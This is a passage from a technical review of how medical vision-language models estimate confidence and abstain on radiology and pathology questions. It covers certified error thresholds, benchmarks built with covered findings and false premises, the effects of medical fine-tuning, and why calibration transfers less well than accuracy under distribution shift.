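| Prompt Ensemble | 62.9% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 14.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| SAPLMA | 62.5% | 58.0% | 57.6% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 14.6% |
| CCPS | 54.1% | 52.5% | 55.4% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 25.3% |
| InternalInspector | 67.3% | 60.2% | 61.4% | 3.0% | 15.0% | 16.3% |
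| BICR | 68.6% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 20.6% | 11.2% | 14.2% |

Training on photographs did little to improve ranking. BICR scored highest on SLAKE and, by a tenth of a point, on GMAI-MMBench, but on PathVQA the untrained token scores outperformed every probe. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared BICR with each of the other estimators over all 15 combinations of model and dataset and found no statistically significant differences. CCPS, designed for text models, was close to chance everywhere.

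Calibration error is a poor guide to which score to use, although the probes did better on it. On SLAKE, CCPS had a lower calibration error than BICR, even though CCPS's ranking was nearly random and BICR's was the best.

Poor calibration was also easy to correct. The researchers applied temperature scaling to P(True), fitting it only on GQA questions, and its calibration error on GMAI-MMBench fell from 32% to about the level of the better probes. As expected, the scaling didn't change coverage at a given error rate.

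Averages can also understate calibration error on less common kinds of image. BICR's calibration error on GMAI-MMBench was 11% over all answers but 22% when every imaging method counted equally, because the score was worse calibrated on the rarer methods. The score would therefore be less reliable at a clinic that mainly uses one of the rarer methods than it was on the benchmark overall.

### A threshold chosen without medical labels

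Suppose a hospital has no marked answers and accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the scores are well calibrated, no more than 20% of the accepted answers should be wrong. The next table shows the results with BICR on the half of each dataset set aside for testing.

| Model | SLAKE: coverage, error | GMAI-MMBench: coverage, error | PathVQA: coverage, error |
|---|---|---|---|
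| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1%, 4.1% | 28.1%, 21.4% | 4.2%, 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.4%, 2.5% | 2.6%, 8.6% | 5.0%, 14.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.7%, 1.4% | 6.3%, 20.9% | 0.6%, 10.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 8.1%, 31.8% | 8.9%, 43.6% | 1.5%, 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.4%, 0% | under 0.1%, 0% | none accepted |

The same threshold was too strict for some models and datasets and too loose for others. On SLAKE, at most 4.1% of the answers it accepted from InternVL, Gemma and Qwen were wrong, but it accepted few. InternVL's error rate rose to 34.6% on PathVQA. LLaVA's exceeded 20% on all three datasets, although its highest rate comes from fewer than 50 answers. Across BICR and InternalInspector, the threshold kept the error rate at or below 20% in 16 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers, and a hospital without labels cannot tell whether its own case would be one of them.

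### Thresholds set on medical answers

A hospital that has some answers marked right or wrong can set the confidence threshold itself. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set the threshold on half of each medical dataset and tested it on the other half, though the probes were still trained on photographs.

The simplest rule takes the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate within 20% on the marked answers. On the test half, the error rate exceeded 20% in 14 of the 36 cases where such a threshold existed. Because the rule chooses the threshold from one sample, it tends to pick thresholds whose error rate was low there by chance.

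A certified threshold allows for luck, because the upper confidence limit on the error rate must stay within 20%, and not just the observed rate. The researchers tried 100 candidate thresholds. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 limits was too low, they gave each candidate only a hundredth of the permitted 5% chance of failure. If a threshold accepts $n$ marked answers and all are right, their limit is

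$$1-\left(\frac{0.0005}{e}\right)^{1/n}$$

Certifying a threshold at a 20% error tolerance requires at least 39 answers without a mistake. A 10% tolerance requires 82, and a 5% tolerance requires 168. On the test half, the error rate at certified thresholds exceeded 20% in only one of 20 cases, by less than one percentage point.

The next table shows what share of the SLAKE questions each model could answer with a certified threshold at 20% risk.

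| Model | BICR | InternalInspector | Token entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8% | 54.6% | 0% | 33.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.1% | 50.7% | 24.4% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best estimator depends on the model and the dataset. Token entropy let InternVL answer 45.2% of the questions but gave Qwen no certified threshold. On GMAI-MMBench, however, token entropy was the best estimator for Qwen, letting it answer 25.2% of the questions, while P(True) gave it no certified threshold. On PathVQA, no estimator gave any model a certified threshold.

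Even the high figures on SLAKE may not hold for new patients. The dataset has only 180 images, with nearly 12 questions about each, and every image appears in both halves. The guarantee therefore covers new questions about those images, but a hospital needs one that covers future images.

In a separate calculation for BICR on SLAKE at 20% risk, the researchers set one shared threshold for all five models and varied what they counted as an independent observation.

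| How the researchers set the threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|
| In hindsight, on the answers used to score it | 34.6% |
| Certified, treating every answer as independent | 26.9% |
| Certified, grouping the answers to each question | 6.0% |
| Certified, grouping the answers about each image | 0% |

An earlier version of the paper reported that the best estimator could handle about a quarter of radiology cases with a guarantee, which is close to the figure in the second row. But five models often make the same mistake on the same question, so their answers contain less information than five independent ones. Treating them as independent makes the confidence limit too narrow.

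The zero in the last row doesn't mean that the answers were bad. At the threshold behind the third row, only 7% of the accepted answers in the test half were wrong, well within the 20% tolerance. With so few images, the researchers could not rule out a much higher error rate on others. A larger set of images might therefore support a useful threshold even if BICR itself stayed the same. (Retraining the probes on marked medical answers also raises coverage.)

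A 20% error rate is also far too high for many medical uses. When the error rate was limited to 10%, even the best estimator gave a certified threshold for only three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with coverage between 10.7% and 26.5%. With a 5% limit, no combination had a certified threshold.

### How far accuracy limits automation

Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that the VLM's competence in a field limits safe automation first, and the confidence score second. Part of this is arithmetic. If a model has accuracy $A$ and ranks its answers perfectly, it can give all its right answers and add wrong ones until the error rate reaches the tolerance $r$. Its coverage is then

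$$C_{\max}=\min\left(1,\frac{A}{1-r}\right)$$

The next table compares this ceiling with the highest coverage any of the nine estimators reached using a single certified threshold for all five models. The certified figures are calculated with answers grouped by question.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Coverage with perfect ranking | Best certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 60.9% | 76% | 11.5% |
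| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2% | 59% | 7.1% |
| PathVQA | 39.5% | 49% | 0% |

The best estimators in the last column were the token scores, which need no training. BICR reached 6.0% on SLAKE and 2.1% on GMAI-MMBench.

Accuracy limits the coverage a model can reach, but it accounts for less of the lost coverage than the researchers' conclusion implies. Even with their low accuracy on pathology, the models could have answered about half the questions at 20% risk if their confidence had ranked the answers perfectly. Most of the lost coverage comes from imperfect ranking and the caution needed when few answers have been marked.

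Low accuracy reduces coverage more than the ceiling alone suggests. Token entropy ranked answers equally well on SLAKE and PathVQA, with an AUROC of about 65%, but certified coverage was 11.5% on SLAKE and zero on PathVQA. When most answers are wrong, the same quality of ranking leaves more errors among the most confident answers, so a hospital can't tell from AUROC alone how many cases a model could handle.

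Ranking also tended to be worse where the models were less accurate. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 across SLAKE's seven body regions and 0.74 across the 19 clinical departments in GMAI-MMBench. These correlations don't prove that low accuracy causes poor ranking, because unclear images could reduce both accuracy and AUROC.

The tasks that a model could take over were often the least useful. On SLAKE, the models named the type of scan correctly 83% of the time, so they could answer all such questions at 20% risk without a confidence score. On questions about abnormalities, accuracy was 43%, and no threshold chosen in hindsight for BICR allowed any automation.

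### The same kind of image from another hospital

Moving from photographs to scans changes almost everything about an image. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) examines another shift, in which a model is given a familiar kind of image from a different clinic. It tests models from the CLIP family, which do not write text. These models compare an image with a short description of each possible diagnosis and convert the degree of match into probabilities.

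The researchers adapted eight such models, four general and four medical, using 16 labelled images per diagnosis. They combined each with seven calibration methods, including temperature scaling, and measured calibration error on images from the same collection and from other collections. They tested shifts from the Messidor collection of retinal photographs to three others, between two sets of chest X-rays, and from one set of tissue images to two more.

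Most methods became less well calibrated on the new collections, and the best method on one collection was no more likely than the others to do well on the next. For each model, the researchers ranked the methods by calibration error on the old and new collections and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when it reverses. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, which suggests that the order doesn't carry over. None of the positive correlations was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence because with seven methods a correlation must be about 0.6 or higher to reach significance.

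A hospital therefore can't assume that the calibration method with the best results elsewhere will remain the best on its own images. Two methods that use the model's predictions from before the adaptation improved on some of the new collections, though they had been among the less consistent methods to begin with. The researchers' own method, which widens the gap between the right diagnosis's score and the other scores, had the lowest calibration error in 10 of 12 settings within a collection, but they describe it only as competitive on new collections.

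Most of the models trained on medical images were better calibrated than the general ones, but MedCLIP did badly on chest X-rays. BioMedCLIP, which was trained on a much broader collection of biomedical images and captions, did better.

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration here too. In a comparison of ways to adapt a model to retinal photographs, PromptSRC had an accuracy of about 72% and a calibration error of 11.5%. Three other methods had accuracies between 68% and 75%, but their calibration errors were only 3.5% to 4.8%.

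The collections in MVC-Bench differ in disease rates and possible diagnoses as well as in camera or hospital, so the results don't isolate the effect of a new scanner. They also cover only calibration error, so they don't show whether correct answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) measured ranking across a similar change of source, but used a model that writes its confidence as a number. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, classified small patches of colorectal tissue. A second set of patches came from different patients, a different time period and a different scanning batch.

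MedGemma's confidence had an AUROC of 49.9% on the first set and 52.8% on the second. Changing the source did not make the confidence less useful because it was already no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. MedGemma stated the same confidence for about 96% of the patches, so a threshold could do little except accept or reject nearly all of them. Choosing which answers to keep based only on the tissue type MedGemma named worked better than using its confidence.

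MedGemma was also weak at the task, with accuracy between 31% and 41%. But Gemma 3 had comparable accuracy, and the probabilities it assigned to the tissue types tended to be higher for correct answers on both sets. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why MedGemma's confidence was uninformative.

### Confident errors and scores that barely vary

One explanation for unreliable confidence is that the model is nearly undecided on many medical questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, compared five measures of uncertainty on a version of MedGemma, using chest X-rays from one familiar and one unfamiliar collection. They argue that being near the decision boundary causes both miscalibrated confidence and answers that change when someone rewords the question. A model almost evenly split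 between "yes" and "no" can switch after a small change in wording.

If that is right, a score that detects close calls should catch many errors but miss those made with high confidence. In an example from *Hallucination-Aware Calibration*, Qwen3-VL-8B reported nothing abnormal, with 95% confidence, on a brain MRI that showed a tumour and swelling. The paper also found overconfidence across three families of open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of medical questions.

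Rescaling can't separate such a mistake from correct answers that also have 95% confidence. The project proposes adding a score for how likely an answer is to be hallucinated, which can change how answers rank by confidence as well as their stated probabilities.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by removing almost all variation in stated confidence. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examined medical VLMs trained with a reward only for correct answers. Qwen's stated confidence was 1 on 1,060 of 1,061 questions, and MedGemma's was 1 on all of them.

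RLCR, which adds the Brier score to the reward, produced only two confidence values here, one at each end of the scale. Another method, DualRead, gave every question a different score. This allows finer thresholds, but they reduce errors only if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

Developers can also fine-tune the VLM with a loss that combines several aims. One version for medical questions has four parts:

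- A calibration term works like the Brier score in RLCR.
- An "anchor" discourages the model from pushing every confidence towards 0 or 1, the failure seen after reinforcement learning.
- A contrastive term ties confidence to the image. It compares four versions of each input, with the image present or absent and the text intact or altered, to estimate how much the model relies on the image and how much on the wording.
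- A stabilising term limits how far the probabilities of the most likely words can move from those of the original model, which protects its ability to answer.

On three sets of medical questions, this loss reduced the calibration error of MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B by at least 60% and improved their ranking by at least 26%, while preserving accuracy. The better ranking is more valuable because rescaling alone could have corrected much of the calibration error. However, better ranking doesn't guarantee more coverage at low risk.

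## Missing evidence in medical images and the effect of medical fine-tuning

A confidence threshold is meant to catch a model that misreads a scan. But a model can also lack the evidence it needs, because something covers the finding, the question describes it wrongly or the image is missing. Several studies from 2026 test how existing general and medical VLMs handle these cases without being trained to abstain. None trained a model to abstain on one kind of image and then tested it on another, so they don't show whether learned abstention transfers.

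### Covered findings and false premises

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 300 radiology cases in public collections. Two radiologists annotated every case and wrote altered versions of each question, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. A fourth radiologist, who had no part in building the test, took it to provide a human reference.

Some versions cover the region that holds the answer with a grey rectangle. Others put a false premise in the question, for example by asking about the size of a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on the left when it is on the right. Each question has five options, and the last is always the safe response, which corrects the premise or states that the image is insufficient. If a model chooses any other option on a false-premise question, Jiang and colleagues count it as a silent failure.

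| Reader | Accuracy, intact cases | Silent failures, false premise | Correct abstention, region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3% | 62.8% | 7.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 55.3% | 31.5% | 12.0% |
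| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 43.3% | 43.0% | 7.3% |

None of the 16 models performed nearly as well as the radiologist. How well a model rejected false premises did not reliably predict how well it recognized missing evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted about as few false premises as Claude Opus 4.7, but it declined only a third as many questions about covered regions. Models tended to fail more often where a mistake would do more harm. Claude accepted 4.2% of the false premises in low-risk questions, such as those about the type of scan, and 28.4% in questions about findings that need urgent care.

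A model can also avoid a false premise without checking the image. Two DeepSeek language models that received no image failed on 42.7% and 37.8% of the false-premise questions, less often than GPT-4o did with the image. They must have chosen the safe option because they had no image or because the wording suggested that the premise was false.

Another version flips the image from left to right. The model should still answer, and the correct answer changes only if the question depends on the side. Claude's accuracy was 72.3% on the flipped images and the radiologist's was 90.7%, both about five or six points lower than on the intact cases.

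False abstention was rare in the one experiment that measured it, a pilot with three models and 80 cases. With the image intact, GPT-5.5 chose the safe option in 2.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 3.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 1.2%. With the marked region fully covered, they chose it in 58.8%, 57.5% and 42.5%. General caution can't explain such a large difference, so these models do respond to the loss of evidence, although they miss it in roughly half the cases. (The pilot took the most common of five sampled answers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the table.)

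Including "insufficient evidence" in the list of answers probably makes abstention easier. When Jiang and colleagues removed the image, GPT-5.5 got only 5.3% of the original questions right. They call this roughly chance, but guessing among five options would give 20%, so the model probably chose "insufficient evidence" most of the time. In Asadi and colleagues' free-text test, leading models described an image that wasn't there more than 60% of the time. The two tests used different models and questions, but the free-text test is closer to ordinary chat, where users don't normally offer "insufficient evidence" as an answer.

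### Describing a skin image before diagnosing it

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain on 88% of them and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Telling it to describe the visible features before deciding raised abstention from 12% to 72%.

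The new prompt may have helped the model detect that the lesion was missing, or it may have made the model more likely to abstain on any image. Distinguishing these explanations requires the abstention rate on uncovered images under the same prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the prompt improved recognition. It increased the model's attention to the image by 30% to 40% while it wrote, and it improved diagnostic accuracy on intact images. However, attention to an image doesn't prove that the model noticed that something was missing. The accuracy gain is also weak evidence against false abstention. MedGemma's initial accuracy on one of the skin collections was only 16.7%, so it could decline many images that it would have misdiagnosed anyway without losing accuracy.

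The model seems to have visual information that it fails to use. Its image encoder can diagnose on its own by matching an image to disease names, and on four collections of skin images it was on average 10 percentage points more accurate than the full model. A prompt that draws out more of this information could well improve recognition.

Both effects may be at work. When He and Chen asked models to judge whether a question was answerable, the models separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, but they also rejected more answerable ones. Missing evidence is also easy to describe when a lesion is covered, because the cover is visible. The same prompt might help less with a photograph that doesn't include the lesion.

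### Which models use the radiograph

A model that barely uses the image is unlikely to detect that the image is wrong. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on the image, using 2,548 yes/no questions. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the radiograph with one from another patient. The correct answer stayed the same in one test and reversed in the other. A perfect reader would change none of its answers in the first test and all of them in the second.

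| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same answer required | Correct answers changed, opposite answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B without images (medical) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

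LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whatever the image showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often in both tests, which suggests that it responded to the change of image but not to the finding. The other three models given images used the radiograph, but they kept about half of their initially correct answers after those answers had become wrong.

MedGemma-27B, which received only the question, outscored two models that had the radiograph, partly because it answered yes to 93% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding was present. On the questions that need the image, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yes and no cases) was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B.

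The researchers also removed the radiograph or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding. It declined 86% of them when given the cat and 45% when given noise, even though the prompt required a one-word answer, yes or no. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B kept answering without an image, and every answer they gave about the cat or the noise was no. "No" is a correct answer to whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia, but a doctor who didn't know the image was wrong would take it as an all-clear.

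Covering the evidence on a real radiograph rarely led to abstention. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding on 452 images. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of their correct answers, compared with 3% to 10% when a rectangle of the same size covered a corner of the image. Since every finding was present, a changed answer meant that the model now reported it as absent. Gemma sometimes declined to answer, but counting those cases as changes raised its share of changed answers only from 29.8% to 33.2%.

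However, an unchanged answer may still be supported. Two radiologists who read 100 of these images changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers when the region was blacked out, because there was often evidence elsewhere in the image. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the radiologist declined most questions about covered regions, but that test offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer. Whether abstention counts as correct therefore depends on what remains visible and which replies the test allows.

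The models were less confident, on average, in correct answers that relied on the marked region. Qwen's average confidence was 82.3% for correct answers that changed when the region was covered and 93.5% for those that stayed the same. Gemma and MedGemma-1.5-4B showed smaller gaps in the same direction. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to discard answers that depended on the marked evidence before those that didn't.

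### How to count a non-answer

The scores in the table leave out questions that a model didn't answer. This matters most for MedGemma-27B without images. In 696 questions, the task was to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report matched the radiograph, and the model's output for 251 of these was a request for the image. Counting those requests as errors lowers its accuracy on all questions from 55.3% to 49.8%, below the 52.0% from always answering no. Its accuracy on the sentence questions alone falls from 46.1% to 29.5%. Gemma-4-26B left few questions unanswered with the original radiograph, so counting them as errors only lowers its score from 68.8% to 67.3%.

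A model without the image is correct to ask for it, but neither way of scoring that request rewards the model. If the request counts as an error, the model would have done better to guess. If the study excludes the request, readers need to know the coverage, which was 90% here, as well as the score.

Some non-answers aren't abstentions. Nearly all of LLaVA-Med's were empty replies. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a second model without images, failed to answer 156 questions, 150 of them because it reached its length limit. Counting these non-answers as caution would credit the models with a skill they hadn't shown.

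### What medical fine-tuning changes

Jiang and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning doesn't yet make models safer, because the two medical models scored far below Claude Opus 4.7. But those models have seven billion parameters each, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Compared with Qwen3.5-9B, which is closer in size, the medical models accepted fewer false premises and declined at least as many questions about covered regions. HuatuoGPT-Vision had an advantage, though, because its training data overlap with two of the collections used to build the test.

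A better comparison uses the same model before and after medical training. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) comes close to this with Gemma-3-4B and its medical version, MedGemma-4B. The paper tests six models on 4,032 brain MRI slices from 250 people and on 70 images of noise or everyday subjects, for which a model should abstain.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | MedGemma-4B |
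|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, tumour present or absent | 46% | 58% |
| Balanced accuracy, brain scan or not | at least 91% | 66% |
| Appropriate abstention on images that aren't brain scans | 73.9% | 50.4% |
| Invented findings in free text | 13.0% | 6.1% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Calibration error | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Medical training improved tumour detection, but only from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The medical version was also half as likely to invent a finding, but it abstained less often on images that weren't brain scans. A plausible reason is that it accepted many of them as brain scans and so had no reason to abstain.

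The model's stated confidence didn't become more reliable in any useful sense. Its calibration error fell by 2.3 points, but its accuracy rose by four points, and if a model is overconfident throughout, higher accuracy alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Its confidence in wrong answers rose slightly.

This comparison uses one pair of small models, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues describe the abstention rates as tentative because there were only 70 control images. The medical version also has a retrained image encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the medical adaptation caused the change.

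*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference in calibration. On 1,179 medical questions with fixed answers, LLaVA-Med had an average calibration error of 44.28%, compared with 27.68% for Molmo-7B, a general model. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration.

Comparing LLaVA-Med with Molmo can't show the effect of medical fine-tuning, because LLaVA-Med isn't a medical version of Molmo. The two models come from different developers and differ in their original training as well as in their medical training. A difference in accuracy alone could also produce a calibration gap of this size. If two models always stated 90% confidence, one that was right half the time would have a calibration error of 40 points, while one that was right two-thirds of the time would have an error of about 23 points.

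Two more models in the same study weaken the case further. LLaVA-NeXT, a general model that shares LLaVA-Med's Mistral language model, had an error of 32.70%, so comparing LLaVA-Med with this more similar model reduces the gap by about five points. MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest error, at 25.62%. Its confidence was still useless for choosing which questions to answer, with an AUROC of 49.6%, and none of the four models had an AUROC above 57%.

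Du and colleagues also tried to correct the model's confidence without retraining. They told the model it would be punished for confident mistakes, challenged its answer, and gave the exchange to a second language model, which set a new confidence. LLaVA-Med's calibration error fell to 26.22%, but its AUROC rose only to 55.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from lowering confidence overall, which helps little in deciding when to abstain.

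Reinforcement learning on medical questions may also weaken a model's use of the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, the researchers' summary of their paper *Beyond Accuracy*, compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions trained further with a reward for correct answers, one on text alone and the other on images and text. Because all three start from the same model, this comparison is better evidence of the effect of training than the one between LLaVA-Med and Molmo.

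The version trained on images and text was the most accurate, at 58.8%. Yet when given an unrelated image instead, it changed its answer only 39.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original model. The version trained on text alone did better on pathology questions with the wrong image (65%) than with the right one (56%). An unchanged answer can still be correct by luck, particularly on yes/no questions, but that should affect all three versions similarly.

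Less use of the image doesn't necessarily mean less abstention. In one example, the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The version trained on images and text declined to answer. The version trained on text alone noted that a chest X-ray isn't suited to judging the liver, but then called the liver normal. This single case shows that a model can recognise missing evidence and still answer.

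The type of training example may matter more than whether it is medical. When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on valid images, unsupported answers more than doubled, even though half of their question sets were not medical.

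## Why calibrated abstention transfers less readily than accuracy

Calibrated abstention here means declining to answer by a rule set on familiar data and getting the same error rate on new data. Some results suggest that it transfers less readily than accuracy. A model can keep answering correctly on new material while its confidence becomes a poor guide to which answers to trust. For example, when a tenth of its test questions came from AdVQA, OFA-Large lost little accuracy, but its own probabilities became almost useless for choosing answers at 1% risk.

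The argument for this claim has four premises:

1. Accuracy requires only that the right answer score highest, while calibrated abstention also requires the size of the score to be right.
2. A threshold chosen on old data carries over only if the relation between score and error does.
3. Training does not determine how a model responds to kinds of invalid input that it never saw.
4. A confidence signal can rest on cues that are specific to the training data.

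All four describe real problems, but new images and misleading cues can also reduce accuracy. The argument therefore holds only where they harm abstention more than accuracy.

### Right answers with the wrong confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the most probable option, its accuracy depends only on how the options within each question rank. Abstention also depends on how confidence compares between questions, and a fixed threshold depends on the actual probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right option 90% on a familiar radiograph, but on one from a new scanner it gives the right option 40% and the other three 20% each. Both answers are correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but a threshold of 80% rejects the second. If the model gives a wrong answer to another question with 60% confidence, lowering the threshold enough to accept the correct answer at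 40% would also accept that error.

Accuracy can also hide differences that matter to a patient. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of someone with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose different care.

However, a model can also be calibrated without being accurate. Fisch and colleagues point out that a model that assigns every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated, even if it can't tell one patient from another. Because the two requirements differ, confidence can become unreliable while accuracy holds, but we can't infer from this how often that happens.

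There is some evidence that calibration transfers less readily than accuracy in practice. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where models kept some of their accuracy. It also cites later work in which larger models and larger training datasets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data, so the difference may be smaller in the largest models.

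### A test that stays 90% accurate

A medical test's accuracy can transfer exactly even when confidence in its results does not. The test in this example correctly identifies 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table gives its results for 1,000 patients at two clinics.

| | Half the patients ill | 5% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 450 | 45 |
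| Healthy, positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, negative result | 450 | 855 |
| Ill, negative result | 50 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Negative results that are right | 90% | 99.4% |

At the first clinic, 90% is the right confidence for every result. At the second, about two thirds of the positive results are wrong, because so many patients are healthy that a 10% false alarm rate produces more false positives than true ones. A system that still assigns 90% confidence to each result will accept all of them at a threshold of 80%.

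Expected calibration error, as usually computed, would not detect this failure. Every result has a stated confidence of 90%, and 90% of all results are right, so the error is zero. Grouping patients by their stated probability of illness instead (90% after a positive result, 10% after a negative one) gives an error of 16 points.

Correcting for the new prevalence repairs the confidence. If $p$ is the old probability of illness, $\pi$ the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

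$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

At the old prevalence, a positive result gives odds of 9 to 1 that the condition is present. When the prevalence odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 19, those odds fall to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. Neither verdict then reaches 80% confidence, so the system abstains on all 140 positive results. It still answers the 860 negative ones, with five errors.

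The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it can't change which of two patients has the higher probability of illness. That is harmless here because the test still separates ill patients from healthy ones as well as before. But if a new scanner made the result positive for half of ill patients and half of healthy ones, the result would carry no information about illness. With 5% of patients ill, the right probability would be 5% after either result, and no adjustment for prevalence could separate the ill patients from the healthy ones.

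The example also depends on equal sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were 80%, accuracy would fall from 85% at the first clinic to 80.5% at the second. So a change in prevalence can reduce accuracy too, though usually by much less than it changes the probability that a positive result is correct.

### When a threshold carries over

A different mix of images can change how confidence relates to error, even if the model handles each image exactly as before. Suppose it states 80% confidence both in a group of answers about clear images, where it is right 95% of the time, and in a group about blurred images, where it is right 65% of the time. If the groups are equally large, 80% of the answers are right and the confidence is calibrated. At a clinic where three quarters of the images are blurred, only 72.5% are right.

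This is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right output for each input does not. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) says that calibration often fails under covariate shift. It argues that importance weighting, a standard correction that gives more weight to old examples resembling the new data, is better suited to accuracy than to calibration.

A threshold can fail even when every confidence value is accurate. Suppose a developer accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence. On the old images, 90 of every 100 accepted answers have 98% confidence and 10 have 80%, so 3.8% are wrong, which the developer considers acceptable. If the new images reverse those proportions, 18.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Accurate confidence still guarantees an error rate of at most 20%, but the developer expected about 4%.

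Learned corrections can fail in the same way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests several ways of estimating confidence for text models. One version, based on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another. The researchers suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement among the model's answers differs between datasets. Another version, which learned its first step from data, transferred better, so the problem depends on the method.

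A strong objection to the whole argument is that a model's confidence often still ranks right answers above wrong ones when its calibration fails. This was true of the text model that Damani and colleagues trained on Wikipedia questions, where a few marked answers could set a new threshold for abstaining. *CALIBER* (2026) compared methods on a 30-billion-parameter text model and found that, on unfamiliar questions, DCPO-lite had the lower calibration error but the CALIBER method had the better ranking. CALIBER is generally the better choice for anyone willing to reset the threshold.

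Calibration doesn't always get worse under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image classifiers were underconfident on familiar images and had lower calibration error under real-world shifts. It also found that shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the initial underconfidence. The improvement therefore seems to come from two errors offsetting each other rather than from confidence tracking accuracy. If a developer had first corrected the underconfidence on familiar images, the same shift would have pushed the model towards overconfidence.

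### New kinds of invalid input

Training rewards a model only for its responses to inputs in the training set, so two models can respond identically to those inputs and differently to others. Ahmed and colleagues' model learned to decline every black image but answered most questions paired with the wrong image, because the loss did not penalize those answers.

A model that never trained on ultrasound must also extrapolate to answer a question about an ultrasound image. The need to extrapolate therefore explains why abstention suffers more only if valid questions have more in common with each other than invalid ones do. This is plausible. Reading a new kind of scan still means finding the answer in the image, and the model's original training probably included many kinds of images. A black rectangle, a cropped lung and a question with a false premise have little in common, and ordinary training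 includes few examples of declining to answer in any of these cases.

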